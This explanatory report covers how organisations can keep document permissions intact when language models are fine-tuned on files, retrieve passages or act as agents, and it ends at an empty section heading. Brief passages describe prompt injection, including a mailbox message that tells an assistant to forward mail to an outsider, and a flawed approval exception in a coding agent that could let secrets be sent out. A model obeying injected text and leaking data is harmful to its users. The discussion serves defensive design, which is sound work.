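# Enforcing data permissions and sensitivity labels in fine-tuned models, retrieval systems and AI agents

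## What are data permissions and labels, and why do language models lose them?

Data permissions are an organisation's rules about who may read, change or share each of its documents. Computers mostly apply them when someone asks to open a file, by looking up whether that person is allowed to. A company's language model assistant can learn from the files, search them or fetch them with a tool, and then write an answer for whoever is asking. That person can receive a document's content without asking to open it, and the system either never checks permissions or checks somebody else's.

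### Who may open a document

The simplest record of a permission is an access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups who may read a document. The list can also state what each of them may do, under the *access control list* definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so one colleague might be allowed to edit a file that another can only read.

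Take a small company where Ana, Ben and Chloe share five documents.

| Document | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Holiday calendar | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Sales forecast | Ana, Ben |
| Sales playbook | Ana, Ben |
| Supplier contract | Ana, Chloe |
| Salary table | Ana |

Lists like these are easy to understand but tedious to maintain. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) notes that every object needs its own list. Once an owner adds someone to a list, that person keeps access until the owner reviews the decision, so people who change jobs keep their old access and gain more.

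Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as nurse or auditor, and gives people roles. If the company had a sales role with access to the forecast and the playbook, Ben's successor would need only that role. This works well until the rules depend on more than a job title. A hospital might want to open health records only to staff who have taken recent privacy training and are on the premises. It would then need a new role for each combination of job, training and location, a problem that Hu and colleagues call "role explosion".

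Their alternative is attribute-based access control, in which rules grant or deny access based on properties of the person, the document and the circumstances at the time of the request. In their example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new hire gets access as soon as the personnel system lists them as a nurse practitioner in cardiology, without anyone changing the rule or the records. Hu and colleagues treat the two older methods as special cases in which the only attribute is identity or role. Each method determines whether a given person may read a given document at a given moment, so each also determines the set of people who may read that document at that moment.

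A sensitivity label is a mark on a document, such as Confidential, that carries rules for handling it. Microsoft, which builds such labels into its office software, stores them as readable text in the file's metadata so that other programs can see them. A label may turn on encryption, or it may only classify the file. It may have little to do with who can open the file. Purdue University's *Microsoft Sensitivity Labels* page describes a default label, General Data, that classes a file's content as public but doesn't give the public access to it. Conversely, a file can be labeled Highly Confidential while its ACL gives the whole company access.

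### What may happen to the content afterwards

An access control list (ACL) determines who may open a document, but not what the reader does next. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) criticized most systems of the time for controlling immediate access to an object without accounting for the paths its information could follow afterwards.

Suppose Ben opens the sales forecast, pastes it into a new file and, as the new file's owner, adds Chloe to its access list. Chloe can now read the forecast, even though every check worked as designed. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes this case and a worse one, in which Ben would never pass the forecast on, but a text editor that Chloe supplied makes the copy without his knowledge. Sandhu argues that an organisation can trust a cleared official to keep secrets out of an unclassified memo, but can't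 trust the software running on the official's behalf in the same way, because the software may do things the official doesn't know about.

A language model counts as software here, and it is an extreme case. People use it to move content out of documents and into new text, so nobody has to plant a copying function in it.

### An order of strictness, and a join

Information-flow control addresses the second question. It attaches labels to data, carries them to everything derived from the data, and checks them before anything leaves the system. Its mathematics comes from military computing. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) modelled a machine in which files have classifications and running programs have clearances, both from the same ordered scale. Files and programs also have need-to-know categories, such as project numbers.

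Sandhu reduces the model that grew out of this work to two rules. A program may read a document only if the program's label is at least as strict as the document's. It may write to a document only if the document's label is at least as strict as its own. The second rule, known as the star property, stops the treacherous editor, because an editor cleared to read the forecast cannot write to a file that Chloe can open. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the same series, exempts trustworthy programs from the star property if someone first shows that they will not cause the kind of compromise the rule exists to prevent. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for a language model.

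Denning stripped out the military particulars. What remains is a set of labels, a relation A → B, meaning that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and an operator ⊕, which gives the label of anything made from two labelled inputs. Under modest assumptions these form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, or join. Two conditions fix the join of A and B:

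- A → A ⊕ B, and B → A ⊕ B. The result is at least as strict as each input.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C. The result is no stricter than it has to be.

Denning supports the first condition with an example. If a system let a program store the sum a + b in a file but not a itself, the program could set b to zero and store the sum, which would equal a.

The join of two labels can be a union or an intersection, depending on what the labels list. Denning describes a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where a label lists the kinds of record that went into a file. Combining a medical file with a financial one gives a file marked with both, so the join is a union. A reader set is a label that lists everyone who may read a piece of data. The join of two reader sets is their intersection, because a reader of the combined data needs permission for every part. A label with fewer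 readers is stricter. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses reader sets for assistants built on language models.

Now let someone write a memo that compares the sales forecast with the supplier contract:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Chloe} = {Ana}

Only Ana may read the memo. Ben may read the forecast but not the contract, and Chloe may read the contract but not the forecast, so the memo would show each of them information they aren't allowed to see. The only other label strict enough for both sources is the empty set, which the second condition rules out because it would exclude Ana too. The memo is therefore as restricted as the salary table, although it contains no salaries. Combining documents does not always shrink the audience. Ana and Ben can both read a text drawn from the forecast and the playbook, and adding material from the holiday calendar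 would not change that.

A text's label depends on the information used to produce it, not on its wording. Denning defines information as flowing from one thing to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. The advice "Order less steel next quarter" quotes neither the forecast nor the contract, but if both were used to produce it, only Ana may read it. This rule is sometimes stricter than common sense. The remedy is declassification, a deliberate and authorised loosening of the label. When the label is a set of permitted readers, declassifying means adding people to that set.

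### Three routes into an answer

The first route is through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific set of data. A company might fine-tune a model on its own files to teach it the firm's products and habits. The model is trained on the text of the documents but not on their ACLs, which stay in the file system. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) lists access control, ownership and licensing among the metadata that training typically ignores. The text itself can survive, because models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce them.

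Wutschitz and colleagues treat each document's ACL as its security label. A model fine-tuned on a collection takes the join of those labels, so it is safe only for people who may read the whole collection. For a model trained on all five documents, the intersection of the reader sets is {Ana}. If the company offers that model to Ben, it has in effect declassified the contract and the salary table for him, whether or not anyone meant to. Later permission changes do not reach the model either. If Ana removes Ben from the forecast's list, the file system will refuse him within seconds, but a model trained on the forecast last month will still contain it until someone retrains or withdraws the model.

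Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change the model's weights. When a question arrives, the system searches a document store for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The search usually runs on an index prepared in advance, and whether the ACLs are kept depends on how that index was built. If it holds only passages, the ACLs are lost, much as they are in training. If it also holds each passage's reader set, or can look it up, ordinary code can check whether the person asking is in that set before the model sees anything. Ben's question about supplier costs then draws on the calendar, the forecast and the playbook, but not the contract. Wutschitz and colleagues favour this design over fine-tuning partly because a new or revoked permission can take effect at the next question, without retraining. Once a passage enters the model's input, though, it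 is plain text like the rest of the input, with no ACL attached.

The third route is the tool result. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and calls tools, such as search or email, over several steps. In the loop Costa and colleagues describe, the surrounding program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program calls it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. A tool that fetches a file can check the ACL, at least for the account it is using, but the result then stays in the conversation, where any later step can use it.

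Suppose Ana asks an agent to read the forecast and the contract and email Ben a summary. Ana is allowed to read both files and send email, so every access check passes, yet Ben receives a summary that only Ana may read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction Denning made half a century earlier. Isolating an agent limits which data it can reach, but governing what it does with data it has legitimately reached requires information-flow control. This is hard to apply to a language model because the model blends all its inputs, which makes it difficult to tell which of them shaped a given sentence.

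### Why a check in code differs from an instruction

A company can state the rule that only Ana may see salaries in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A good model will usually comply. But the model receives instructions, the question, retrieved passages and tool results in a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies the basic weakness as the lack of any built-in separation between instructions and data.

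Prompt injection exploits that weakness by placing instructions in material that a model reads, which the model then follows against its user's interest. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant summarising a mailbox in which one message contains an instruction to forward another message to an outsider. Developers have tried marking the boundary between instructions and data and training models to respect it, but persistent attackers have kept getting past both defences. Models can also leak data without an attacker, by misreading what a user wanted or calling a tool for no good reason.

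Output filters have a different weakness. They check the finished answer and block it if it appears sensitive, so they depend on its wording. A filter that looks for salary figures will not block "Chloe earns more than Ben". Writing the filter as ordinary code ensures that it always gives the same result for the same text, but the model can still express the same fact in other words.

By contrast, a check on the label happens before the salary table can enter the prompt. When Ben asks a question, a few lines of code check whether he belongs to the set {Ana}. He does not, so the table stays out. Neither what Ben types nor text hidden in a document affects this check, and no one can get the model to quote a table it never received. This is deterministic enforcement, a check by ordinary program code that gives the same decision every time, whatever the model outputs. Bell and LaPadula were already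 insisting on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy" in 1973.

The difference matters most when someone keeps trying. If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker would probably do better by learning from each refusal. Instructions and filters are still useful as extra layers because they reduce how much the other defences have to catch, but they are a poor choice for the only layer.

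A deterministic check works only if it runs before every action that could release data, which security engineers call complete mediation, and if the rule it applies is right. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its list of exceptions once included a simple network test that a prompt injection could use to send secrets out. The code enforced the list correctly, but the list should not have included that test. Similarly, if someone leaves the salary table readable by everyone, the check will let Chloe read it.

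The check also needs a label, which limits where it can run. Code can intervene before each tool call or before a retrieved passage enters the prompt. But once a model has been trained on restricted documents, its weights contain no separate passages to check against a set of permitted readers. The only decision code can still make with certainty is who may use the model at all.

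## Who may use a model fine-tuned on restricted documents?

How tightly a company must restrict access to a fine-tuned model depends on how much of the training text the model can reproduce. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned small open models on a million short passages at a time. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 exactly, unless the base model could already do so.

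After a single pass through the data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised 0.015% of passages from web pages, 2.6% of passages of computer code and 4.6% of passages from the emails of Enron, the failed energy company. Email is probably the closest of these to what a company keeps in its files. Across five models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorisation rate by about 2.5 for chatbot conversations, 2.7 for code and 6.8 for web pages, though five models are too few to estimate these multipliers precisely.

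These rates are a rough guide to the danger. Much of the memorised email was probably disclaimers and other repeated text, because repetition within the fine-tuning data was a major reason passages were memorised. The test also supplies the true opening of each passage, which Ben would not normally have for a document he can't open. However, it counts only exact copies, so it misses restricted content that the model paraphrases.

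Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, argue that a model can also leak restricted information by paraphrasing it. In their example, a model learns a firm's pay policies from personnel files and reveals them to an employee outside the personnel department. They don't measure this kind of leak, but it is hard to doubt, since companies fine-tune models so that they absorb this kind of knowledge. A model's failure to produce a fact today is also weak evidence that the fact is gone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, found that further training could make private facts recoverable again from a model that had once learned them, but not from a model that never had.

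### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues, like Wutschitz and colleagues, conclude that a company may give someone a fine-tuned model only if that person is allowed to read every document used to tune it. They don't try to estimate how much the model has retained, and a single forbidden document is enough to rule the person out.

Wutschitz and colleagues also gave the formal reason why this is enough, using a property called non-interference. Write D for the company's documents, U for a group of users, and D_U for the documents that everyone in the group may read. Let f(x, D, U) be the system's answer to question x for that group. The system satisfies non-interference if, for any two collections D and D′ with D_U = D′_U, and any set of possible answers S,

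Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S].

This means that changing the documents that the group can't read does not change the odds of any answer. Suppose the company tunes a model for Ana and Ben on the three documents they share. Training doesn't use the salary table, so the model behaves the same whether Chloe earns 40,000 or 80,000, and Ben can't use it to find out which. This holds for any prompt, even if Ben has a copy of the weights. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of what models memorise, which is its main advantage over arguments based on the percentages above.

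The rule is sufficient but stricter than necessary. It will sometimes bar Ben from using a model because of a document from which the model learned nothing.

It also depends on starting with a model that hasn't already been trained on restricted documents, and Bhatt and colleagues specify a publicly pre-trained base model. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on new data can make a model output text from its earlier training, and gives the example of *New York Times* articles extracted from ChatGPT after tuning through its public interface. So if a company fine-tunes last year's tuned model again, users of the new model need permission for last year's documents as well as this year's.

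### Choosing the people and the documents together

Under the rule, a company must still choose who may use a model and which documents to train it on. Bhatt and colleagues represent the permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, people or groups on the other, and a link wherever an ACL lets someone read a document. A biclique is a set of people and a set of documents in which every person is linked to every document. A model trained only on those documents and offered only to those people therefore satisfies the rule.

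The five documents from the small company produce four bicliques that cannot take in another person or document without breaking.

| People | Documents they may all read | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | Calendar, forecast, playbook | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Ana | All five | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Ana, Chloe | Calendar, contract | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Calendar | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Giving more people access to a model can only shrink the set of documents it may be trained on, since every user must be allowed to read all of them. A model for the whole staff could be trained only on documents open to everyone, such as the holiday calendar. Training a model for every possible group would avoid this compromise, but the number of groups roughly doubles with each new employee. A system can attempt the same thing with less training by combining separately trained parts for each user.

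Training on fewer documents doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Wutschitz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to predict the abstracts of scientific articles, and scored it by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a sample of 50 abstracts from one publisher, the untuned model scored 10.6, a model tuned on the whole collection scored 10.4, and models tuned only on articles that the abstract's authors could read scored 8.5. This comparison favors the models tuned on fewer articles, because those articles included the one whose abstract they had to predict. Still, a sales team may lose little if its model is trained without the contracts.

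If an administrator names the group in advance, a program can find the documents by going through the files once and keeping those that everyone in the group may read. If the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most links. This is much harder because the number of possible groups grows exponentially, from seven for three people to about a million billion for 50. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large graph. Some searches can skip many of the groups, but they are still slow on the dense graphs common in companies.

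Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, which relies on companies having many documents but few distinct ACLs. For each distinct ACL, a program collects every document that all the people on it may read, and multiplies the number of people by the number of documents. It drops results below a minimum size and keeps the largest. In the small company it tries four lists, since the forecast and the playbook share one, and correctly picks Ana and Ben. (The published procedure also looks for further people who can read the whole collection. It can never find any, because the document that supplied the list is itself in the collection.)

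The shortcut finds the true maximum when the best group is exactly some document's ACL, but can miss it otherwise. Suppose two documents list Ana, Ben and Chloe, and two others list Ana, Ben and Dan. The program finds a group of three people with two documents, which gives 6 links. Ana and Ben could share a model trained on all four documents, which would give 8, but the program never tries that pair because no document lists only the two of them.

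Counting links is also a crude measure of how useful a model is. It gives the holiday calendar the same weight as the supplier contract, although a company that mainly wanted help with purchasing would do better with the model for Ana and Chloe. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important people and documents more weight, but leave that to future work.

### Microsoft's version, and what happens when permissions change

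Microsoft offers an initial version of this method in Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, a service that lets large customers tune models on their own files. According to an early Microsoft FAQ, the service automatically excluded any file that the security groups chosen for a model couldn't open, and suggested other groups that would let more files in. Even so, Microsoft advised customers to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data". Only the group chosen when a model was created could see it, and Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for people who couldn't see a model was to ask an administrator to add them to that group.

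Microsoft later rewrote the documentation, and the newer answers no longer include the exclusion rule. In its overview of the service, Microsoft promises that tuned agents honour the ACLs of the training data and return only what a user may see. On the same page, it writes that access controls, file permissions and sensitivity labels "can be applied" during model tuning, which sounds more like an option than a guarantee.

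According to Microsoft's administrator's guide, the service copies the selected files into a snapshot, along with their access control lists (ACLs) at that time, and does not update the snapshot when the files change. At first, only the people and groups configured during tuning can use the agent, but its owner can change who it is shared with at any time. The guide does not mention any check that people added later have permission to read the training documents.

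Suppose Ana tunes an agent for herself and Ben, then removes Ben from the forecast's ACL. As Microsoft describes the design, Ben can still use the agent until Ana stops sharing it with him. If Ana shares the agent with Chloe, Chloe gets a model trained on two files she can't open, unless the service runs a check that the guide doesn't mention. A company can reduce the first problem by using one security group for both the files and the agent, so that removing Ben from the group ends his access to both.

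Repeating the check whenever someone opens the agent would be more dependable. Ordinary code could keep a list of the training documents, look up their current ACLs and admit only people who appear on all of them. Ben would then lose access promptly, without retraining. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that security must survive changes in ACLs, but list this as a future extension. Deleting a document takes more work. Microsoft tells customers that they must retrain if someone whose data went into a model makes a valid deletion request under privacy law. Customers can also delete the agent, which removes the model and the snapshot.

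A company's data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which detect marked or sensitive content and block its use or transfer, also do not carry over from the original files to the snapshot. itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning* (2026), a repost of a Microsoft notice, calls this "a functional deviation administrators should be aware of".

Microsoft is moving Copilot Tuning to Copilot Studio, according to a later notice that itelio reposted as *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*. Microsoft scheduled tuning to stop by 20 August 2026, with a preview in Copilot Studio from September and general release from December. In the meantime, agents that already use tuned models keep running with the permissions their owners last gave them.

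### Scrubbing, filters and differential privacy

The all-documents rule is restrictive, and Bhatt and colleagues defend it by arguing that less restrictive protections fail. They base this argument on how those protections are designed and do not test them on fine-tuned models, so it needs checking against other work.

Scrubbing removes sensitive details before training. It suits names and account numbers, which have a recognisable form, better than a business plan, which may be sensitive throughout. Even scrubbed names may be recoverable. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites attacks that reconstruct removed details from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

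In a more targeted version, Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which passages a model would memorise, then removed the riskiest 10% before tuning. Memorisation fell from 3.7% to 1.9% on code and to zero on web pages and books, with almost no loss of usefulness. Removing a random 10% made little difference. Targeted removal is well worth doing, but Ben still has no right to the remaining 1.9%, and the test doesn't measure whether the model can paraphrase a business plan.

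Output filters, including DLP tools, depend on wording, and those that check only the text of an answer also can't identify which document it came from. This matters because Ana may be allowed to read a sentence that Ben is not. A company could build a filter that compares each answer with all the documents the asker isn't allowed to read, but it would probably still miss a paraphrase.

Differential privacy is a more serious rival, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can influence the trained model, usually by capping the effect of each training example on the weights and adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ only in one person's data, and let f(D) be the model that results from D. For every set S of possible models, the guarantee is

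Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the odds may shift, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the person's data makes no difference. At ε = 1 it can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times. Wutschitz and colleagues note that in theory only ε values up to 1 offer meaningful protection, although values as high as 10 have made actual attacks less effective. Lower ε values need more noise, which tends to make the model less useful.

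The guarantee weakens quickly when confidential information is spread over many related records, as business information tends to be. Suppose 20 documents discuss a planned merger, and the company trains with ε = 1 for each document. A model trained on all 20 can be compared with one trained on none by swapping the documents out one at a time. Each swap can multiply the odds by e (about 2.7), so 20 swaps can multiply them by e²⁰, or about 485 million, even before counting δ. The actual change may be much smaller, but a limit this high offers no useful assurance. To bring the limit for the whole group back to 2.7, the company would have to train with ε = 0.05 per document and accept far more noise. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that differential privacy becomes unworkable at the scale of a department's files, and this calculation supports their conclusion for files as closely related as these.

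Segal and colleagues try to avoid the loss of usefulness with a different guarantee. They combine two models so that the result stays close to both, and smooth away all but the fine-tuning changes that matter most to the next token. Under stated assumptions, they prove a limit on what an attacker can extract, and they observed no loss of usefulness in their tests. This weakens the claim that provable protection must make a model useless. But the guarantee requires at least one of the two models to be safe on the question asked, so it offers little help if both have learned about the merger from different documents.

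Defenders of differential privacy can reply that the all-documents rule may leave a model with no users. If a hospital group tuned a model on the notes of 100,000 patients, probably no clinician would be allowed to read all of those notes, so under the rule nobody could use the model, even if it learned only how doctors abbreviate drug names. Differential privacy permits such general learning while limiting what the model reveals about each patient. Wutschitz and colleagues prefer other methods, but they allow for this one by treating the training as a declassification once someone with authority over the records has agreed on a value of ε.

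The reply is persuasive when each secret belongs to one patient and the guarantee covers all of that patient's notes together. It is weaker when records overlap, as with relatives or correspondence between colleagues, because the hospital may not know which records to count as a group. It fails for the merger documents because the company wants to hide what the 20 documents have in common.

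## Can one system keep separately trained parts for different users?

A company can train a separate part, with its own weights, on each group of documents that share the same permissions, and leave the main model unchanged. Ordinary code then chooses which parts to use each time someone asks a question. Ben's questions would run through the part trained on sales documents and never through the part trained on salaries. The all-documents rule then applies to each part instead of the whole system.

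### What an adapter adds, and what switching it off removes

The usual separate part is an adapter, a small set of added weights that a company trains while the base model stays frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Write W for one such matrix and h for the list that reaches it. The base model computes Wh. With an adapter switched on, it computes

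Wh + BAh,

where A and B are two thin matrices. A squeezes h into a much shorter list, whose length is the adapter's rank, and B expands it again. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64 adds 2 × 4,096 × 64, or about 524,000, which is roughly 3% as many.

Training changes only A and B, so everything the adapter learned from its documents is in the term BAh. Omitting that term gives exactly the base model's output. This satisfies the non-interference condition because nothing computed from those documents is used to produce the answer, whatever the prompt.

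As under the all-documents rule, the base model must never have been trained on the documents, because switching off every adapter leaves W unchanged. An operator who permanently adds BA to W to save a little computation on each question can no longer switch the adapter off unless they keep a copy of the original W.

### One adapter for each security domain

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to organise such a system. It groups records into security domains, where all the records in a domain require the same credentials. The small company has four domains: the calendar, the two sales documents, the supplier contract and the salary table. Ben may use the calendar and sales domains, Chloe may use the calendar and contract domains, and Ana may use all four.

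The program around the model checks who is asking, looks up that person's domains and attaches the list to the question. A stored map links those domains to their adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues call a response relevant to a set of domains if the model generates it with the parameters that those domains' data changed, plus any parameters that no domain changed. Access control is correct if every response is relevant to the domains of the person who asked.

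"Relevant" here describes which weights produced an answer, not how well the answer suits the question, so one can prove a design correct without reading any output. If each adapter trains only on its own domains, and the program switches on only the permitted adapters, forbidden data cannot affect the response. The proof is short because it assumes that the program identifies each person's domains correctly and that nobody can tamper with the list. The hard part of the problem is therefore handled outside the model, by the kind of code that already controls access to files.

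People with access to several domains complicate this, and Jayaraman and colleagues compare three ways to serve them:

- **Activate** trains one adapter per domain, switches on all of a user's adapters at once and averages their effects.
- **Merge** trains the same adapters, then combines their weights in advance into a single adapter for each set of domains that some user holds.
- **Union** trains a new adapter on the pooled data for each such set.

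For Ben, Union means training an adapter on the calendar, the forecast and the playbook, which is the same model that the all-documents rule would allow him to share with Ana. Union applies that rule again for each new combination of permissions, so the amount of training can grow quickly. With n domains there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, so four domains could require 15 adapters and 20 domains could require more than a million. Each domain appears in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these combinations, so with four domains the company might have to train on the salary table eight times.

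Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer adapters than this, and the number can't exceed the number of people. The small company needs only three. But if every employee has a private mailbox, each has a unique combination, so a firm of 5,000 would need 5,000 Union adapters. Merge needs as many combined adapters but can produce them without further training.

### What an audit can measure

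A proof about the design doesn't show that the code loads the right adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore describe an audit game. An auditor logs in as a user with one set of domains, S_u, and asks a question drawn from that set's data. The auditor then logs in as someone whose domains, S_v, do not overlap with the first set, and asks the same question. If the system works, the first account should get a noticeably better response. The difference is the access advantage, and the system passes if

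average of [score with S_u − score with S_v] ≥ α,

where the scores run from 0 to 1 and α is a threshold that the auditor sets. Ben's and Chloe's accounts would not work for this test, because both include the calendar, and overlap shrinks the difference. The auditor needs test accounts, such as one that has only the contract domain and another that has only the salary domain.

The score has two versions. The Utility Gap Index compares how useful the answers are, for example how often they match the correct answer word for word. The Domain Distinguishability Index uses membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a passage was in its training data. A simple test measures how well the model predicts the passage, since models usually predict text better if they have trained on it. The auditor switches on one domain's adapter, then scores passages from that domain's training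 data and from another domain's.

The index is the chance that a random passage from the active domain scores higher than one from another domain, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some domains are easier to predict whichever adapter is active, but the index averages both directions for each pair of domains, which cancels that advantage. If the adapters made no difference, a value of 0.7 in one direction would come with 0.3 in the other, which averages to 0.5.

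Jayaraman and colleagues tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five public datasets, each divided into three to ten domains. With one domain per user, five membership tests gave average scores between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the datasets. The fifth dataset was PubMedQA, a set of medical questions that the researchers had divided into ten domains by automatic clustering. On this dataset, four of the tests scored 0.77 to 0.90 with Llama and 0.88 to 0.99 with Mistral. The remaining test, which corrects for how well the base model already predicted each passage, scored 1.00 with both models.

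The researchers also tested a system without separate adapters. They marked each question with a phrase such as "use domain 1" during both training and use. This system scored between 0.50 and 0.59, so the index does detect a mechanism that has no effect.

The three designs differ more clearly in usefulness. This table shows the gap in word-for-word accuracy with Llama when each user has two domains.

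| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Mistral showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, with gaps of 0.27, 0.21 and 0.62. Averaging adapters makes them interfere with one another, and Jayaraman and colleagues found that performance collapsed when Activate combined more than two domains. Merge performed better than Activate with more than two, but it also declined steadily. Union kept its gap even with more than four domains.

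Memorisation can account for much of a large gap. When each SimpleQA adapter covered one domain, the Llama adapters correctly answered 55% of their training questions but only 2% of new questions from the same domains. The gap of about 0.5 in that test can only have come from the training questions. This is good evidence that memorised answers disappear when the adapter is off, but poor evidence that the adapters are useful. A single ordinary adapter trained on all ten domains correctly answered 17% of the new questions, whereas each separate adapter had only about 400 examples to train on. On the much larger RCV1 dataset, separation did not reduce accuracy on new items, which was 18% against 17% for the ordinary adapter.

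Access control can hold even when the accuracy gap is small. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a gap above 0.2 as sufficient evidence that access control is working. Merge falls short of that on SimpleQA because merging made the adapters worse at answering any question, although the same proof covers it. They therefore prefer the distinguishability index, and argue that high scores on it confirm that access control holds even when usefulness drops.

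That claim is too strong. Suppose one salary record in a thousand ends up in the training data for the sales adapter. When the auditor compares sales records with salary records, the leaked record can lower the score by at most 0.001, yet Ben may be able to extract it. The index is also only as good as the best available membership test, as Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic problem is that the index tests for a large difference between two domains, whereas a leak test should check that the system Ben uses does not differ at all from one that never trained on the salary table. The index is good for detecting when a server is loading the wrong adapter, but the assurance that nothing leaks has to come from the proof, together with a check that each document went to the right adapter in training.

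### Choosing and mixing adapters for each question

Activate gives the holiday calendar as much influence over Ben's answers as the sales documents, whatever he asks. *AC-LoRA*, developed by Lazier, Dhar and colleagues (2025) at Huawei, weights adapters by their relevance to the question. It stores each adapter with embeddings of the documents that trained it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system embeds each question and compares it with the stored embeddings for the adapters the user may access. It then retrieves the closest adapters and mixes their outputs according to the similarity scores.

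Suppose Ben asks about steel sales, and the similarity scores are 0.9 for the contract adapter, 0.8 for sales and 0.2 for the calendar. The permission check excludes the contract adapter, however relevant it is. If the system makes the weights proportional to the remaining scores, each layer computes

Wh + 0.8 × (sales adapter's output) + 0.2 × (calendar adapter's output).

No one has to prepare this combination in advance. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), a later method that also uses one similarity score to choose and weight adapters, explains that an adapter's output is linear in h, so mixing the outputs gives exactly the same result as merging the adapters with the same weights. The system can therefore merge adapters for each question instead of storing all 2ⁿ combinations.

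The router, the component that decides which adapters to use, can leak information if it is trained on everyone's data. For example, it could learn from the salary table that questions about a certain name should go to the salary adapter. *SEQR* (2025) avoids this by choosing the adapter whose output is largest for the question, which requires neither router training nor access to data across domains.

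AC-LoRA has a smaller leak by design. According to Huawei's documentation, if the user can't access the most relevant adapter, the system can hint that the most relevant information may not be accessible. The hint helps someone who needs to request access, but it also makes the response depend on documents the user can't read, which breaks strict non-interference. If Ben asks whether the company plans to cut salaries in his team, he may learn something from the hint alone. A company that wants the full guarantee would need to turn the hint off or give the same general notice with every answer.

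A slightly earlier paper, *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman et al., 2024), also retrieved adapters by permission. It treated web domains in a public collection of web text as separate access categories, trained adapters on them and asked models to complete documents. With the right adapter, Llama-2 had a perplexity of 2.4, where lower is better. When that adapter was withheld and the system had to use the next best, perplexity rose to 15.2. For Mistral, it rose from 1.9 to 28.2. These results show that the knowledge was mostly in the adapter, but some may also have been in the base models, which had probably seen some of the same public web pages.

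How well mixed adapters work depends on what the user asks. Lazier and colleagues report that AC-LoRA matched or beat the leading mixing methods on two datasets. Merging has also improved since the SVD-based technique that Jayaraman and colleagues used. *LoRAccord* (2026) reports that, on eight medical image tasks, simple averaging kept 87.4% of the separate adapters' performance, an established method called RegMean kept 97.3%, and the paper's new method did slightly better.

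However, each of those tasks draws on one dataset at a time. Ana might ask whether the steel in the supplier contract will cover next quarter's forecast, which requires facts from two adapters. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* finds that averaging or selecting adapters often fails to combine knowledge from logically separate datasets, especially if the base model's training covered little of the subject. Both methods work better when the datasets share a pattern of reasoning or reusable code. So mixed adapters may be least useful to the people with the widest permissions, who have the most to gain from combining documents. Union avoids this problem by training on the documents together, but has the drawback already described.

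### Sharing general knowledge across domains

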